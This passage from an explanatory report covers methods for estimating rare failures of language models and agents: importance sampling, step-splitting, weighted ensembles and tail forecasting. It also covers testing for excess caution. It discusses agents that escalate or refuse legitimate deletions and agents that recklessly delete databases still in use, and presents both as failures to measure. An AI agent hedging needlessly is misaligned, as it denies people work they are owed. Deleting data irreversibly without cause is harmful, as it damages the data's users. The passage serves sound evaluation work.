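Here f(y) is 1 if output y is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability of y under the original model, and q(y) is the probability of y under the altered model. The ratio p(y)/q(y) gives less weight to failures that the altered model makes more common, just as losses that are over-represented in training are given less weight.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights. In the setting that was easiest to check, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. Its estimates were still rough, with a 95th-percentile error that averaged a factor of about 16 for these events when using 128 samples. The models were small,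 with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. If the altered model rarely produces one important kind of failure, the tester may never see it and may greatly underestimate the risk.

Another approach breaks a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six successive steps with a 10% chance each. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method of this kind. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its outputs, copy those that seem to be heading for failure and give the copies less weight. The estimate is right on average whichever outputs they copy, but choosing poorly makes it much noisier. In their main comparison, the best method of choosing was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while choosing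 at random was less than a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number a model will receive in use. It predicted the frequency of behaviours that hadn't appeared in testing, but its predictions depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, and assuming a log-normal curve led to extreme underestimates.

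Testers can also narrow the set of cases they need to sample from. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that if a proof rules out failure in all but a share w of cases, the number of samples needed falls to w times the original. If permissions prevent the agent from deleting 90% of databases, about 150 cases without a failure, drawn from the remaining 10%, can give the same assurance as 1,500 drawn from all of them.

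Estimating how much a model's output varies at random doesn't show how often its forecasts are wrong. An agent might delete a database every time it sees a certain set of logs, and only the database's users can tell whether that is a mistake.

### Testing for too much caution

An agent that escalates every decision will pass any test that counts only harmful actions, and an agent that always orders 100 will never run short, however much stock it wastes. The tester should therefore include cases in which acting on the likeliest outcome is correct, and record the losses from unnecessary hedges. Such hedges are usually quick to find because they occur in ordinary cases. If an agent refuses half of the deletions it should make, ten such cases will almost certainly include at least one refusal.

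Recklessness takes longer to show up and can even improve the average result of a short test. Suppose 0.5% of apparently abandoned databases are still in use. In the long run, an agent that deletes these databases immediately saves an average of $572 per database, while one that waits a week saves $587. But there is about a 61% chance that a test of 100 deletions includes no mistakes, so in most tests of this size immediate deletion looks better, saving an average of $600 per database compared with $590 for waiting.

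Large errors can also cancel out in an average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated GPT-5-mini's average confidence at 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But within groups of cases, its confidence ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high. A tester should set separate limits in advance for recklessness in each group and for the cost of unnecessary hedges, and fail an agent that exceeds either one, even if its average is good.
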